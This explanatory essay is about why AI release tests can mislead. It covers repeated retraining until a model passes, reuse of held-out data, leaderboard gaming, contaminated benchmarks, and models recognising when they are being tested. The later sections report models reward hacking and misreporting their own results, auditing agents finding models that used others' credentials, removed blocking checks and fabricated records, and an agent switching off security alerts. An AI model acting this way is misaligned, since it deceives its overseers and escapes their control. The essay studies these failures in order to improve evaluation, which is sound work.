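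The main reason is that nobody has optimised the assistant against the doctors' evaluation. Scoring 64 answers to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would use the reward about 2 million times, and training would keep adjusting the model to raise the scores. The doctors give one verdict after training has finished, so training can't have used it to find answers that exploit any mistakes they make. This is only a difference in degree, and it shrinks each time the company uses a verdict to decide what to try next.

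### Retraining until the model passes

Suppose an unacceptable assistant has a 5% chance of passing, because the 500 answers might happen to contain few invented studies. The company fails the test, retrains the assistant and tries again. If the retraining never fixes the fault and luck is independent each time, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The company could then release an assistant no better than the first one, with a test result that nobody falsified.

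Real attempts are not independent. Successive versions of an assistant resemble one another, so if the doctors reuse their questions, the next version may well fail for the same reason as the last. The chance of a lucky pass is then below 64%. But if the company trains on the answers that failed, the assistant may learn to cite real studies for those 500 questions while still inventing studies for others. The chance of passing could then be far above 64%.

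Testing again after a repair is reasonable, since the company has no other way to find out whether the repair worked, but it has to count the attempts. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 5% over 20 independent attempts, the chance on each attempt must be about 0.26%. The pass-all certificate described earlier would then need about 240 requirements, only twice the original 120.

### Reusing held-out data

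Adaptive reuse is the statistical term for choosing what to test next based on earlier results from the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how easily this can spoil a test. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

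A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set, by at least one standard deviation in each. About 500 of the 10,000 features should pass this check by chance. The analyst then combined 500 features into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on both sets. The analyst had used the held-out set only to check features, but doing so selected features whose chance correlations appeared in both sets.

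Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the averages are close, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the held-out average is close to it. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false result.

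Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n². The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

Another of their results is easier to apply to a release decision. If everything an analyst has learned from a test fits into k bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with a fresh test. A company that retrains until it passes can learn even less. Before each attempt, the only possible history is that every earlier attempt failed, so 20 attempts multiply the chance of a lucky pass by at most 20. So if an outside evaluator runs the 240-requirement test privately and reports only "fail", the 5% guarantee still holds after 20 attempts on the same questions, however the company adapts.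 If the evaluator also lists which requirements the model failed, there are up to 2²⁴⁰ possible reports after each attempt, so the bound becomes useless.

Like the pass-all certificate, these guarantees apply only to the population the examples are drawn from, and they do not cover faults the test never measured.

### Tests that have worn out

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the rules of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers, let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4.

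To test the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error are about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is not unusual, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from it. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers' simulations also show inflated scores, although the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

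Developers whose models appear more often on the Arena also collect more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

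Tests can also become less informative without anyone trying to game them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real repairs to open-source software, and its problems and solutions are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes.

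OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct code. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so models had little room to improve without knowing or guessing what the flawed tests required. Epoch AI, an outside research group, also labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

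OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and in it OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about a tenth of the set. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass them.

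These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but OpenAI uses such measurements in deployment decisions. A contaminated test overstates a model's ability, while a test that rejects correct code understates it. Understating ability is the worse error if the company wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

### When models recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, even fresh and secret questions may fail to show how it behaves in use. Better judges can't solve this problem. If the health assistant invented studies in 2% of test answers and 10% of ordinary ones, the doctors could grade every test answer correctly and still underestimate how often it does so in ordinary use by a factor of five.

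OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its models detect tests more readily with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The clues include synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a lab called Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

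It is harder to say how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The clearest example comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), who gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

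On most of the tasks in a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts, and peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But some attempts that looked like grading errors turned out to be cases where the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited a flawed task that nobody had designed as a trap. The model's low rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker might therefore partly reflect how easily it recognises the scenarios as tests. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and softened the title after a reader's comment. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from the model working that out for itself, and the model may simply have taken the added line to mean that shortcuts were unwelcome.

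A study OpenAI researchers published in November found the opposite effect. They compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respect Warnings" and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning included references to being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

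The researchers think the important factor was how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack. However, the purpose may have been easier to identify in cases that were also easier to handle, so these figures don't prove that identifying it caused the higher success rate. The researchers also acknowledge that the test cases matched real ones only approximately.

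Telling a model that it is being watched can also change its answers. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by an average of about 5 to 50 points depending on the model. The rules were worded differently for each value, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

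Together, the studies suggest that a test can overestimate or underestimate how often a model misbehaves. The company can't correct for this by assuming every result is too favourable. It needs evidence from real use to measure the direction and size of the error for its own assistant.

### How bad can a model that passes be?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies the worst case for a rule under which developers compare an agent's values directly with people's and deploy any agent that comes close enough. This check is stronger than any real release test, which has to infer values from behaviour. Once deployed, the agent optimises the world for its own values with increasing power.

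In the paper's railway example, an agent controls two switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, but two turns cause a crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

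The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings. If the check allows disagreement on a quarter of them, the agent passes, and then crashes the trains because it values that outcome most.

The general theorem covers any finite set of states X. People give each state a value between 0 and 1, and an agent passes if its values differ from theirs on at most a share β of the states. An agent is catastrophic if increasing its power drives the average value to people down to the lowest possible level, whatever method of optimisation it uses. If people don't value all states equally and consider no state perfect (a value of 1), then

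$$\text{some catastrophic agent can pass} \iff \beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The proof works like the railway example. If the check allows even one disagreement, an agent can pass while giving the worst state a value of 1 and agreeing about everything else. If it allows none, only an agent with exactly the right values passes. A railway with 20 switches has about a million settings, so a random sample of 10,000 would miss a single disagreement 99% of the time.

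The limit is less strict if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic agent must then disagree with them about every perfect state and at least one other, as long as people assign at least three different values to states. If the straight route were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the check would have to allow disagreement on half the settings before a catastrophic agent could pass.

Checking that an agent cares about all the right things doesn't remove the danger either, because it may still weigh them badly. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant agent entirely gives up customer satisfaction to serve more meals.

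The theorems show that a bad agent can pass, but not how often. Suppose the railway agent misjudges one randomly chosen setting, giving it a random value between 0 and 1. It has a 1 in 4 chance of misjudging the crash and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of valuing the crash above the best setting, so 2.5% of such agents would prefer the crash. Real training doesn't make errors at random in this way, so the true chance could be much lower or much higher. The paper leaves the question open because the answer depends on which values training tends to produce.

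A release test can therefore be good evidence without ruling out the worst case. How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the model can do. A health assistant that writes one answer at a time can't drive the world to its worst state, while an agent that runs a railway might come closer.

### Keeping a test useful

The easiest protection is to record every attempt. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena publish all scores permanently and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, for example three. A release evaluator could do the same and report how many versions failed before one passed, so that readers could tell a first attempt from a twentieth. This would not catch a developer who practises privately on similar questions.

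Evaluators can also write new questions and keep them secret. OpenAI calls for more privately written tests, because material on the public internet can end up in training data. Such tests cost more, and although they prevent a model from remembering answers, it can still recognise that it is being tested. Making tests realistic helps, but is difficult. Even when OpenAI builds simulations from real, anonymised conversations, an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal the test.

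Examining a model's internal activity might reveal something that its behaviour in a test does not, but a detector that finds planted flaws can fail on those that arise through training, as Wen and colleagues found. Reading the model's written reasoning is easier, and the OpenAI researchers measured evaluation awareness this way. But a detector loses its value once training optimises against it. If developers trained models not to mention tests, for example, the remarks could disappear while the models still recognised the tests.

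Developers can also search for failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often such failures occur in real use.

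Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find before release. Suppose the health assistant gives a disastrous reply in one conversation in 100,000. A test with 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the company expects a million conversations a day, it could start by giving the assistant to 1% of users. Over 30 days, those users would have about 300,000 conversations, with a 95% chance of at least one disastrous reply. They would receive three such replies on average, compared with 300 if everyone had used the assistant.

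Staged release limits the harm but still exposes some people to it, and the company learns from that harm only if it notices it. Someone who is given an invented study may never find out, so the doctors would need to keep checking a sample of real answers. The company must also be able to withdraw the assistant, as OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because other people already have copies.

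Monitoring after release has the great advantage of covering real work, during which OpenAI's models seldom mentioned being evaluated. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. Such attempts need not be malicious. One agent inside OpenAI switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it thought this included the monitoring system's notifications. Like any other test, monitoring can also become less informative if developers keep retraining a model until the alarms stop.

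The remaining option is to optimise less. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends designs such as quantilisers, which limit how far a model can exploit an error that the check missed. The health company can similarly stop training once the assistant is good enough, and send the doctors one version instead of the best-looking of 20. It gives up some performance but has a better reason to believe the result.
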